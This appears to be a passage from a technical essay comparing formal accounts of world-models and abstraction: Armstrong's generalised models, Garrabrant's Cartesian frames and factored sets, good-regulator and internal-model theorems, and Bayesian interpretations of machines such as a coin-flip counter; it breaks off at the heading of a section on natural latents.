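The original definition, even where it works, does not cover the situations that cause splintering. Armstrong calls a new model a *refinement* of an old one if a partial function from the new environments maps onto all the old ones and is a morphism for some distribution on the new environments. The red, furred egg has no counterpart in the old model, so by the first inequality this distribution must give it probability zero. A separate "improvement" step then replaces the distribution with a better one. According to Armstrong's slides, most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements, but the category does not integrate improvements. The morphism covers the rubes and bleggs, on which all versions of the reward agree, and leaves the egg to a step outside the category.

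### The examination of 2022

In May 2022 a category theorist taking a course on AI safety published an examination of the formalism. The theorist approved of its objects, and in particular of recording a model's predictions instead of its equations, since any choice of equations would limit which models the formalism could express. But the theorist argued that nobody had yet identified the right morphisms, and category theorists can prove little about a category until someone decides what its morphisms represent.

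This decision can determine whether the category has a terminal object, which is an object to which every object has exactly one morphism. Among models whose states all have positive probabilities that add up to 1, the model with one state is terminal under Armstrong's inequalities. If any relation counts as a morphism, there is no terminal object, because any two of these models have at least two relations between them, one that connects every pair of states and one that connects none.

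The examiner's main objection was that a relation only specifies whether feature values are compatible, while the beliefs in a generalised model are probabilities. Two feature values may be compatible but very unlikely to occur together, as in the sealed box, and a relation cannot represent how unlikely they are. The weaker conditions for imperfect morphisms did not help, because it was no longer clear what the relation meant when the models disagreed about the world, and none of the conditions covered a Bayesian update. Some of the conditions also use the probability of individual states, which is zero for every exact value of a continuous quantity such as temperature.

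As a possible fix, the examiner proposed replacing relations with joint distributions over the worlds of both models, so that a morphism is a joint distribution with marginals Q₀ and Q₁. Armstrong's theorem had shown that at least one such distribution exists for every original morphism. The proposal makes the choice of distribution part of the morphism.

The examiner did not say how these morphisms compose, but for finite models there is a natural rule. Let P(x, y) be a joint distribution for M₀ and M₁, and R(y, z) one for M₁ and M₂. Define

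S(x, z) = Σ P(x, y) R(y, z) / Q₁(y),

where the sum runs over all y with positive probability. Adding up R(y, z) over z gives Q₁(y), which cancels the denominator, so S has the right total for each x, and likewise for each z. The identity gives each pair (x, x) the probability of x. With three morphisms in a row, both ways of bracketing lead to the same double sum. These joint distributions therefore form a category.

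The rule assumes that x gives no further information about z once we know y. P and R do not imply this, so it is an extra choice, but it suits abstraction well. If we go from the four arrangements of atoms to the two temperatures and back, S gives 0.125 to each pair of arrangements with the same temperature, whereas the identity would give 0.25 to each arrangement paired with itself. The composite keeps the temperature and loses the arrangement, as it should. For the sealed box, the morphism now specifies how temperature and pressure are correlated.

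Updates remain a problem. If a and b have probability 0.5 each and the new model has only a, with probability 1, the only joint distribution with these marginals pairs both old states with a. This merges a and b, as the earlier relation did. The examiner had offered the proposal for models that agree with each other, and thought that some sensible class of morphisms would also cover updates, but did not define one. Another obstacle was technical, because computing marginals requires a distribution to be defined on enough sets, and Armstrong's distributions may be partial.

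Armstrong expected that the right definition would let him prove, as theorems about the category, that some methods of updating models are safe and that others must fail. A universal property might pick out the smallest model that meets given criteria, as one did for Jenner's sequences of utilities. Armstrong planned a more technical post once readers had commented on the choice of morphisms.

### A thinking tool

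In a footnote to *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong wrote that he was initially "not fully sold" on category theory, though he thought that fitting an idea into its form makes one think carefully. In the comments he said his opinion had changed a bit, because he had seen from the exercise how general relations could connect different models. When a reader offered to work out the structure of the category, he replied that he would first look at practical questions of model splintering and then see whether the formalism was useful for them.

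Armstrong presented the category at the same Topos Institute summit as Wentworth. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh writes that the talk was about what generalised models make easier to compute and what they make harder. The slides include a translation to Cartesian frames, another formalism for agents and their worlds. They end with a list of weak points, where Armstrong writes that features fit badly into the category and that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand", although understandable transitions had been one of his four aims.

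Armstrong's sequence *Generalised models* has five posts, none later than July 2021. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had moved to a company, Aligned AI, and was experimenting with image classifiers. One test used photographs of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with each photograph's label also printed on it. Given a smiling face with "sad" printed on it, the classifier should detect that its training data fit two different concepts and propose both. This is the problem of the red, furred egg, and the company worked on it with ordinary machine-learning methods.

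Armstrong told his interviewer that the formalism could express any change of ontology, so he no longer feared finding two unrelated models. He didn't consider this much of an achievement, because universality is easy to achieve in mathematics, and toy examples where extending a concept works are as simple to construct as ones where it fails. He did not know whether the category was useful beyond helping him think, and expected experiments to settle the question.

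## An agent with an umbrella: Cartesian frames at different levels of description

Armstrong's generalised models list what can happen and how likely it is, but they don't mark which features an agent can choose. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, built a framework that starts from the agent's choices. He published it in 2020 as a sequence of LessWrong posts and called its basic objects *Cartesian frames*. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduced part of the framework to philosophers, who usually take an agent's options as given and ask which is best.

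### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and the function · gives the world a·e that results when the agent takes a and the environment takes e. We can draw a frame as a table. In Garrabrant's example, the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny.

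| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

Mathematicians call such a table a *Chu space*. Garrabrant gave it a new name because he interprets it as one way of dividing the world into an agent and everything else. Alexei, the video-game player, is always separate from his game, but in a Cartesian frame the separation is part of the description, and the same four worlds have other frames. Swapping the rows and columns gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and the person is its environment.

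An event is a set of worlds. The agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can *prevent* the event if some row lies entirely outside it. An event is *controllable* if the agent can do both. Having an umbrella is controllable here, because the top row contains only worlds with an umbrella and the bottom row contains none. Rain is not controllable, because each row has one rainy world and one sunny one.

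An event is *observable* if, for any two options *a* and *b*, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as *a* whenever the event occurs and the same world as *b* whenever it doesn't. This agent can't observe rain, because it has no option of carrying the umbrella only if it rains. To let the agent look out of the window before choosing, we can add two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
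| Carry it only in rain | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

With all four rows, rain is observable. The definition depends only on what the agent can base its choice on, not on eyes or sensors. Oddly, this means an agent with a single option observes every event, since "if it rains do a, otherwise do a" is just a.

No event can be both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option e. For example, an agent that could both see and control whether it was going to carry an umbrella could carry one exactly when it saw that it wouldn't, which is a contradiction. To prove the general claim, suppose the event S were both. When the environment takes e, the agent would have an option a that puts the world outside S and an option b that puts it inside. Because S is observable, the agent would also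 have an option c that copies a inside S and b outside it. If c·e is in S, it equals a·e, which is outside S. If c·e is outside S, it equals b·e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions.

### Morphisms between frames

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions in opposite directions, g : A → B and h : F → E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

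The function g translates each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent, and h translates each environment of D back into an environment of C. The equation requires both ways of computing the resulting world to agree. There is a morphism from the two-row umbrella frame to the four-row frame that sends each option and each kind of weather to itself. There is none in the other direction, because no option in the smaller frame matches "carry it only in rain".

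We can read a morphism from C to D as a recipe for D's agent to do whatever C's agent can do. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post in the sequence, makes this precise by using morphisms to describe which events an agent can ensure. For an event S, let 1_S be the frame in which the agent has one option and the environment picks any world in S. A morphism from 1_S to C selects one option of C's agent and matches each environment of C with a world in S, which by the equation must be the world that option produces in that environment. So such a morphism exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S.

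If there is also a morphism from C to D, we can compose it with the morphism from 1_S to C to get one from 1_S to D. D's agent can therefore ensure everything that C's agent can. Composition is enough to prove this, though we could also prove it directly from the tables.

### Wet or dry

Someone who cares only about staying dry could merge three of the four worlds into "dry" and call the remaining one, no umbrella in rain, "wet". This defines a function p from the detailed worlds W to the coarse worlds V = {wet, dry}. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post, shows that every function p : W → V induces a functor from frames over W to frames over V. The functor applies p to each entry of the table and leaves the options unchanged. It also leaves g and h unchanged, because applying p to both sides of a morphism's equation gives the same equation for the coarse worlds.

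With only "wet" and "dry" as entries, the umbrella row becomes (dry, dry) and the other row becomes (wet, dry). The agent can ensure "dry" by carrying the umbrella, but it can't prevent "dry", because the sun may shine. It can prevent "wet" but not ensure it. So the agent no longer controls any event, although it has the same two options as before. Other coarse descriptions of the same agent give different results. The table omits the event that contains every world and the event that contains none, which are always observable and never controllable in these frames.

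| Coarse worlds | Row for carrying it | Row for leaving it | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, dry | dry, dry | wet, dry | none | none |
| umbrella, no umbrella | umbrella, umbrella | no umbrella, no umbrella | both | none |
| rain, sun | rain, sun | rain, sun | none | both |

The agent has not become weaker or stronger in any of these cases. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* states that an event we can express at both levels is controllable at one exactly when it is controllable at the other. "Dry" was not controllable in the detailed frame either. The wet-or-dry description cannot express the controllable event, because it groups worlds with and without an umbrella together under "dry". Whether something looks like an agent with power over its world therefore depends partly on which events the description can express.

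The window makes no difference when the only worlds are "wet" and "dry". In the four-row frame, carrying the umbrella only in rain gives the row (dry, dry), the same as always carrying it, and carrying it only in sun gives (wet, dry), the same as never carrying it. Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if they are the same once we delete duplicate rows and columns, so the frames with and without a window are equivalent in this sense.

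The coarse frame also shows a weakness in reading morphisms as comparisons of agents' strength. Consider a second frame with one option, one environment and the single outcome "dry". There is a morphism from the umbrella frame to this one because sunshine keeps the agent dry whichever option it chooses. There is also a morphism back because carrying the umbrella keeps the agent dry whatever the weather. By this test, each agent is at least as strong as the other, even though only the agent in the umbrella frame has a real choice.

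Observability behaves differently from control. An observable event stays observable in a coarser description that can express it, but an unobservable event can also become observable in a coarser description. Rain became observable in the last row of the table, where the agent's two options had become identical. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives a less trivial example, in which an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, and either stay cool or get hot by wasting energy.

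If the worlds record only the number and the answer, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, because for any two of its strategies it also has one that switches between them depending on whether the number is prime. If the worlds also record temperature, primality is no longer observable. The AI can stay cool by always saying "prime" or always saying "not prime", but it has no strategy that switches between these two based on primality, because it can't answer correctly and stay cool. The post concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the thing observed. This makes sense for an embedded agent, because its thinking is a physical process with side effects that a coarse description often leaves out.

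The functor exists for every function p, including one that merges all worlds into one. The squares for the pot of water required the summary to be compatible with stirring and boiling, but a Cartesian frame has no dynamics to constrain p in this way. So the functor can translate a frame into any coarse description, but its existence doesn't show whether that description is good.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, the problem of knowing whether the best act in a simplified decision problem is still the best in a fuller one. In the wet-or-dry frame, carrying the umbrella is never worse than leaving it. In the detailed frame, someone who hates carrying an umbrella in the sun may prefer to leave it. The functor gives the exact relation between the two problems, but choosing between them still requires judging which details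 matter.

### Agents inside agents

Morphisms can also be used to define a *subagent*, which standard models of a single agent and its environment can't easily represent. One kind of subagent results from a commitment. For example, the agent without a window is a subagent of the one with a window, because the agent with a window could commit to ignoring the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues call this an additive subagent, since adding options to it gives back the larger agent.

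The other kind, a multiplicative subagent, is a member of a team. Suppose Ann can lock the front door of a house and Ben can lock the back door. As a team they can ensure that both doors are locked. In Ann's frame, Ben's choice belongs to the environment, so she can prevent this outcome but not ensure it. In general, if the world depends on x, y and z, the team chooses (x, y) and its environment determines z, while Ann chooses only x and her environment determines (y, z).

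One categorical definition covers both kinds. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks the world outright and whose environment has only one option. Then C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a composite of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥. Each environment e of C gives one morphism to ⊥, which sends an option a to the world a·e. So the definition requires that, for every environment of C, we can treat C's options as options of D. Ann meets this requirement because, once we fix Ben's choice y, each choice x of hers gives the team's choice (x, y).

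Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can build every subagent in two steps. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and then we take one member of the resulting team. This decomposition theorem does more than restate a known idea in new terms, because the definition with ⊥ uses neither commitments nor teams.

Garrabrant also used subagents to describe time, in the last post of the sequence. In his example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number, with Yosef picking the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe's digit is not observable in Yosef's frame, because his first choice can't depend on it. If we move his first choice into the environment, we get the frame of a later Yosef, who can observe Zoe's digit but no longer controls the first one. Garrabrant proves that as more of an agent's choices move into the environment, controllable events can only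 disappear and observable ones can only be added. Comparing frames therefore gives an order in time, although no frame represents time explicitly. He published the post with a list of open problems that includes *Category-theory-first approaches*.

### Free choice and missing probabilities

A frame assumes that the agent can choose freely from its options, which are the rows of the frame's table. Deterministic physics with a fixed starting state allows only one history, so it does not supply several rows. Someone has to decide which alternatives count as options before applying the framework, and a thermostat or the weather can be the agent as easily as a person can. Frames are therefore useful for comparing ways to draw the boundary between agent and environment, but not for locating an agent in a physical system.

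The definitions are also as strict as the commuting squares for the pot of water. Garrabrant adds a third kind of environment to the umbrella example, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row then contains the meteor world. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, only that it has one if there is no meteor, and it can't prevent that weaker event. So it controls nothing, however unlikely the meteor is. Garrabrant and colleagues can restore control by deleting the meteor's column, which they call *assuming*, but a modeller has to decide when this is reasonable. They leave a probability measure over environments to future work.

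The definition of a frame allows infinite sets of options, but the list of open problems includes extending observability to infinitely many alternatives and treating agents that randomise. Garrabrant considers uncertainty about logic a major open problem. An agent may not know the millionth digit of pi, but that digit is the same in every possible world, so a table of possible worlds does not represent this ignorance well. He also writes that he is "not especially proficient in category theory" and thinks someone who is could rewrite the framework and improve it a great deal.

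Armstrong showed how to treat Cartesian frames as generalised models. A natural way to do this is to take the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world as three features, and allow only the combinations (a, e, a·e). A morphism (g, h) then becomes a relation that connects (a, e, a·e) with (b, f, b⋆f) when b = g(a) and e = h(f). The equation for morphisms guarantees that connected combinations have the same world, and composing two morphisms corresponds to composing their relations.

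The translation can fail when probabilities are added. The morphism that gives the umbrella agent a window connects each of the four original combinations with itself and the two new policies with nothing. If the new model gives either policy a positive probability, Armstrong's second inequality fails. This happens because a frame records only which policies are available to the agent, such as carrying its umbrella only in rain, while a generalised model must also assign them probabilities.

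### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant later moved on to a different framework, *finite factored sets*, and explained why to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Cartesian frames take the function from options and environments to worlds as given, and he came to think it needed an explanation. In particular, the table assumes that the agent's choice and the environment's can vary independently, and he wanted to derive that independence from something simpler.

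Garrabrant also wanted to replace the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows show which variables affect others. Pearl's methods can infer some of these arrows from statistical data. Garrabrant objects that they work badly when one variable is a coarse version of another, and he thinks agents produce such pairs all the time. A chess player predicts what will follow a move, the prediction affects the move, and the move affects what follows. Treating the prediction and the outcome as one variable creates a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow. Garrabrant would treat the prediction as a separate, coarser variable that comes earlier.

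But a coarse variable is a function of the detailed one, and Garrabrant's favorite inference methods don't allow variables that determine each other. For example, a graph might contain a room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, along with a heater that responds to it. The two temperature variables contain the same information, so no data could show which one the heater responds to. Pearl's graphs still require an answer, because the arrow to the heater has to start at a particular variable. Garrabrant thinks there is no answer, since he regards a variable as nothing more than its information.

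In a finite factored set, a variable is a *partition*, which divides a finite set of worlds into groups according to the answer to a question. The modeller chooses some partitions as basic *factors*, so that each combination of their answers picks out exactly one world. In the umbrella example, "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" are factors, because each of the four pairs of answers fits one world. "Wet or dry?" can't be a factor, because all groups of a factor must have the same size, and "wet" contains one world while "dry" contains three. It is still a variable, and we can compute it from the two factors.

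Garrabrant says that one variable comes before another if every factor needed to determine the first is also needed to determine the second. Having an umbrella depends on one factor and getting wet depends on both, so having an umbrella comes first. A coarse version of a variable never needs more factors than the detailed version, so it never comes later. Coarse variables can therefore appear alongside detailed ones without an arrow between them, a feature Garrabrant found missing from Pearl's graphs.

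The new framework also changes the definition of a subagent. An employee is a subagent of a company if, once we know the company's decisions, the employee's choices give us no more information about the part of the world we care about. This is similar to the earlier requirement that morphisms to ⊥ pass through the larger agent, but the new condition stays the same if we exchange the employee and the world. Garrabrant told Filan that the new definition may have lost something in the conversion, and that he was more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets. He had what he called a vague hope that agents are systems with two conflicting orders in time. For example, when someone drives to a shop to buy food, the meal comes after the drive in physics but before it in the plan.

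## A counter that tracks a coin: when a physical system has a world-model

Someone who plans a drive to the shop has a model of where the shop is. Jenner and Armstrong took such models as given and studied how they relate to the world or to one another. But a brain, a thermostat or a robot is also a physical mechanism that moves from state to state, and it isn't obvious what makes those states a model of anything. An early answer from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, was that any system that controls something well must be a model of what it controls.

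### The good regulator theorem

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argues that regulating a system requires making a model of it. In the paper's set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcome, so that it varies as little as possible.

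Suppose a control unit has to keep a room at 20°C with two identical strong heating elements and a weak one. It needs either strong element in freezing weather, the weak one in cool weather, and no heating in warm weather. A unit that tosses a coin to choose between the strong elements does this perfectly. But its response is not a function of the weather, so it isn't a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense. Their theorem covers only regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", which excludes the unit that tosses a coin. For the regulators the theorem covers, the response is a function of the system's state, and this function is all they mean by a model.

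Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore proves less than its title claims, as Wentworth and John Baez had noted in blog posts. The function can also be trivial. In a house that never needs heating, the best control unit leaves the heating off whatever the weather, so the model is again empty.

The abstract of *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* draws the corollary that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. But a brain must infer the state of its surroundings from limited evidence. Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

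### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the *internal model principle*. Suppose a motor repeatedly turns a drum through four positions. The drum pushes a platform left at positions 1 and 3 and right at positions 2 and 4, and a controller has to keep the platform still by pushing the other way. Once the platform is still, the controller can't tell from its position which way the drum will push next. The controller must therefore alternate between pushing right and pushing left on its own, in step with the drum.

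Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate one version of the principle with four assumptions:

1. The environment (the drum) runs on its own, and the controller sees the full state of the thing it controls (the platform).
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
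4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The conclusion is a commuting square of the kind Jenner used, with the drum as the detailed system and the controller as its model. The function between them sends drum positions 1 and 3 to "push right" and positions 2 and 4 to "push left".

The first three assumptions already imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The proof is very short because assumption 3 practically guarantees that the square commutes. Adding the fourth assumption gives a model of the environment alone, but Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify in practice. They also object that assumption 3 rules out many real controllers. If random gusts hit the platform and the target allows a small margin of error, the controller has to keep reacting to the gusts, and the principle does not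 show that such a controller has a model. If the drum always pushed left, a controller with the single state "push right" would be enough.

In both results, the regulator's state is a function of the state of the world. Learning from uncertain evidence does not fit this pattern. Suppose a device counts the excess of heads over tails. A coin that lands heads two times in three can produce any such count, so no function from coins to counts can describe the device.

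### Reading a counter as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, reverse the arrow and map the machine's states to beliefs about the world. A *machine* in their sense has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule, possibly random, for moving to a new state after each input. An *interpretation* of the machine adds two things:

- a model of some hidden part of the world, which gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and the next input;
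- an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each machine state y a probability distribution over the hidden states, which we treat as the machine's belief.

The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from y to y′, the belief ψ(y′) is what Bayes' rule gives for the belief ψ(y) and that input. When the hidden state h stays fixed, as the bias of a coin does, the *consistency equation* is

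ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′),

where φ(s | h) is the chance of input s if h is true, and P(s | y) is the chance of s according to the belief at y. If P(s | y) is zero, the equation allows any new belief, because Bayes' rule gives no answer for an input the machine considered impossible.

Take a counter that starts at 0, adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. Suppose the coin lands heads with chance either 2/3 or 1/3, and both are equally likely at the start. Heads is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in its favour and each tail halves them. At count n, the odds are 2ⁿ to 1. For heads, the square is

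```
                 add 1
     count n ------------> count n + 1
        |                      |
      ψ |                      | ψ
        v                      v
     odds 2^n -----------> odds 2^(n+1)
               Bayes' rule
```

There is a similar square for tails, and both commute. We can check the equation for heads at count 1. The first hypothesis has probability 2/3 there, so the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The chance of heads at count 1 is 5/9, and the first hypothesis has probability 4/5 at count 2, so the right side is 5/9 × 4/5 = 4/9.

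### One counter, many world-models

Now suppose the two possible chances of heads are 3/4 and 1/4. Each head triples the odds, so a count of n means odds of 3ⁿ to 1, and the squares commute as before. Virgo and colleagues give this version as an example, though their printed formula has an error that makes the two probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

| Count | Odds, chances 2/3 and 1/3 | Chance that the next flip is heads | Odds, chances 3/4 and 1/4 | Chance that the next flip is heads |
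|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.63 | 27 | 0.73 |

The two readings give different predictions for the next flip, but the counter doesn't output a prediction, so its mechanism gives us no reason to prefer either reading. The same is true for any pair of chances p and 1 − p, and for uneven starting odds. The counter could also track something other than a coin. If a sensor in a doorway adds 1 when someone enters and subtracts 1 when someone leaves, we can read count n as certainty that n more people have entered than left. This interpretation is also consistent, with a hidden state that changes at each step. Newman's objection to structural knowledge applies here too, since the same pattern of updates fits several subjects.

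Some interpretations of the counter fail. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.5. A head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.9 by 1.8 and a tail multiplies them by 0.2, so a head followed by a tail leaves 0.36 times the original odds. But these two flips return the counter to its starting state, so its belief should not have changed. The mechanism therefore limits which world-models we can attribute to the counter, although it does not single one out.

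Virgo and colleagues also prove that some machines have only trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every state. This holds for any finite-state machine in which every input can lead from every state to every other, however small the chance. The belief after an input depends only on the old state and the input, so the interpretation must assign the same belief to every state the machine might land in, which here means all of them.

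This makes the definition very fragile. An eight-bit memory chip in which each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping at each step has only trivial interpretations, even if it counts coin flips almost perfectly, because the consistency equation depends on which transitions are possible but not on how probable they are. A real counter also has a maximum value, at which another head leaves the count unchanged even though it should double the odds. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate Bayesian reasoning, but they don't provide any.

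### Choosing an interpretation

One response to the many readings is to accept them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo replace the test of prediction with a test of consistency, which requires knowledge of the machine's inner workings. On their view, the observer chooses the interpretation, but whether it fits the machine is a matter of fact. The counter's several consistent readings prove that the dynamics alone need not determine the beliefs. The further claim that beliefs are nothing more than a stance is philosophical, and no theorem could prove it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's outward behaviour. Our counter has no outward behaviour,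 so we would have to add some to apply this approach.

Another response is to choose the reading that fits the actual environment. Researchers working on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, derive a system's model from the real dynamics of its surroundings. If the coin comes from a bag with equal numbers of coins whose chance of heads is 2/3 and coins whose chance is 1/3, this favours the reading with odds of 2ⁿ. But if there is only one coin, its chance of heads does not determine which alternative belongs in the counter's model. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor also want to allow for wrong beliefs, such as those of a machine moved to a new environment, so they keep the attributed model separate from the real world.

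The 2025 good regulator paper does prove a theorem about the environment, using sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The observer chooses a *good set* of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset R of the good set is closed under the dynamics, so that a system that starts in R stays there. We can then read the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

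For example, a thermostat turns a heater on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches off if its sensor reports "high" (21°C or more), switches on if it reports "low" (19°C or less), and otherwise does nothing. If the good set contains all temperatures from 19 to 21°C, R is the cycle

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

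So the "on" state means "19 or 20" and the "off" state means "20 or 21". If the heater is on, the temperature after one step of heating must be 20 or 21, and a reading that is neither high nor low leaves only 20. The thermostat stays on, which still means "19 or 20". This belief is true, but it loses the information that the temperature is exactly 20. Virgo and colleagues allow this, so their condition is weaker than a commuting square. The new belief must include every possibility that correct reasoning leaves open, and it may include more.

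Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when we can interpret it as having a model of that environment, updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. The proof translates each condition on R into a condition on beliefs. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, it covers complicated regulators and agents with limited sensors. But it proves only that such an interpretation exists. If we wired the same thermostat to a pump that had to keep 19 to 21 litres of water in a tank, the theorem would let us interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about the volume of water.

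The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so its belief about the door can never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, but they accept that the theorem covers both and leave measuring the difference to future work. For this reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always start by building a model.

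Goals and actions provide more evidence about a machine's beliefs. Biehl and Virgo use *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), decision problems with hidden states, sensor readings, actions and rewards. A machine counts as solving such a problem if its beliefs are consistent and it always outputs the best action given those beliefs. They prove that these beliefs change exactly as the standard solution requires for any input the model allows. To show that such machines exist, they build one from a known problem with two hidden states and two actions. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability of one hidden state, and the machine switches actions at about 0.119.

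Goals do not remove the ambiguity. Suppose we add a light to the counter that is on whenever the count is 3 or more, and we treat the light as a bet that the coin favours heads. A winning bet earns 1 and a losing bet costs 6, so betting is worthwhile when the odds are above 6. With odds of 2ⁿ, this first happens at count 3, where the odds are 8, so the light is on exactly when betting is worthwhile. With odds of 3ⁿ, the light should already be on at count 2, where the odds are 9, so these stakes rule out the 3ⁿ reading. But if a losing bet costs 20, the 3ⁿ reading fits and the 2ⁿ reading does not. Observers who know the stakes can choose between the readings, but in Biehl and Virgo's definition the rewards are part of the interpretation and are never an input to the machine.

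### What category theory adds to Bayes' rule

For the coin, it is enough to know that each flip multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor instead state the consistency equation in a Markov category, using diagrams of random processes, drawn as boxes connected by wires. They prove that if a deterministic machine is consistent at each step, its belief after any sequence of inputs is the correct one given the whole sequence. The same proof covers both finite lists of hypotheses and continuous quantities. We could also prove the finite case without category theory, by repeating the one-step argument.

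Composition also lets one machine inherit interpretations from another. Suppose a larger machine records the numbers of heads and tails separately. Subtracting tails from heads gives the state of our counter, and the resulting square commutes, so the larger machine inherits every interpretation of the counter. A circuit likewise inherits the counter's beliefs if a suitable square relates its voltages to the count. The larger machine also has interpretations that the counter can't support because it doesn't record the number of flips, such as a belief about every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1.

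The clearest gain is the link Baltieri and colleagues found between control theory and Bayesian reasoning, which had developed separate ideas of a model. They apply the same definition of an interpretation in a different Markov category, where an arrow gives a set of possible results instead of their probabilities. They prove that every model in the sense of the internal model principle then gives a consistent interpretation. For example, the platform controller's state "push right" is interpreted as the belief that the drum is at position 1 or 3, which becomes "2 or 4" after one step. These interpretations are limited, because the beliefs never overlap and the controller learns nothing from its observations. Still, the shared definition allows an exact comparison of the two ideas of a model.

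*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) goes further and derives this kind of belief updating from an *adjunction*. An adjunction is a pair of functors in opposite directions, where arrows out of the result of one correspond one to one with arrows into the result of the other. Adjunctions provide universal properties, so Bayesian updating here follows from a general construction rather than being assumed separately. *Compositional Active Inference* (St Clere Smithe, 2021) describes a related use of composition, reasoning backwards through a process with several stages by combining the Bayesian reversals of the stages.

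The good regulator theorem itself hasn't yet been extended using category theory. Its proof uses only sets and functions, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious. The notation can also hide disagreements. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* reports that listeners at one of Virgo's talks on the theorem gave the same symbols different formal meanings. Virgo and colleagues suggest that category theory might help to remove the observer's choices by studying all boundaries, goals and ways to achieve them together. They mention this only as a possible direction, alongside numerical scores for comparing interpretations and biological reasons for preferring some goals, such as an organism's survival.

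## Coin flips and shared concepts: natural latents compared with categorical definitions

The counter that tracks a coin fits many world-models, and its mechanism doesn't determine a unique one. Two people can likewise predict the same flips but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell asked when such people must still share a concept. Their answer uses probability theory and no functors, so it is a good comparison for the categorical definitions.

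### Information that travels far

Wentworth had defined abstraction as the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A game of telephone shows why little information qualifies. Suppose a message contains two yes-or-no answers, and each person in a chain passes on the first correctly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. After twenty people, the first answer is still intact, but the second is right only 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a guess.

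In any such chain, the amount of information about the original message can only shrink and can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Whatever survives then passes through every later link almost unchanged, and we could recover it from any of them. Information that travels far is therefore also redundant, in that many places contain it. The rest is lost on the way, as Jenner noted about Wentworth's stricter diagram.

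Wentworth conjectured in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most human concepts summarise information of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* points out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before they heard it. This is some evidence that people's concepts converge, but it doesn't establish which mathematical property the shared concepts have.

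### Two tickets and two batches of flips

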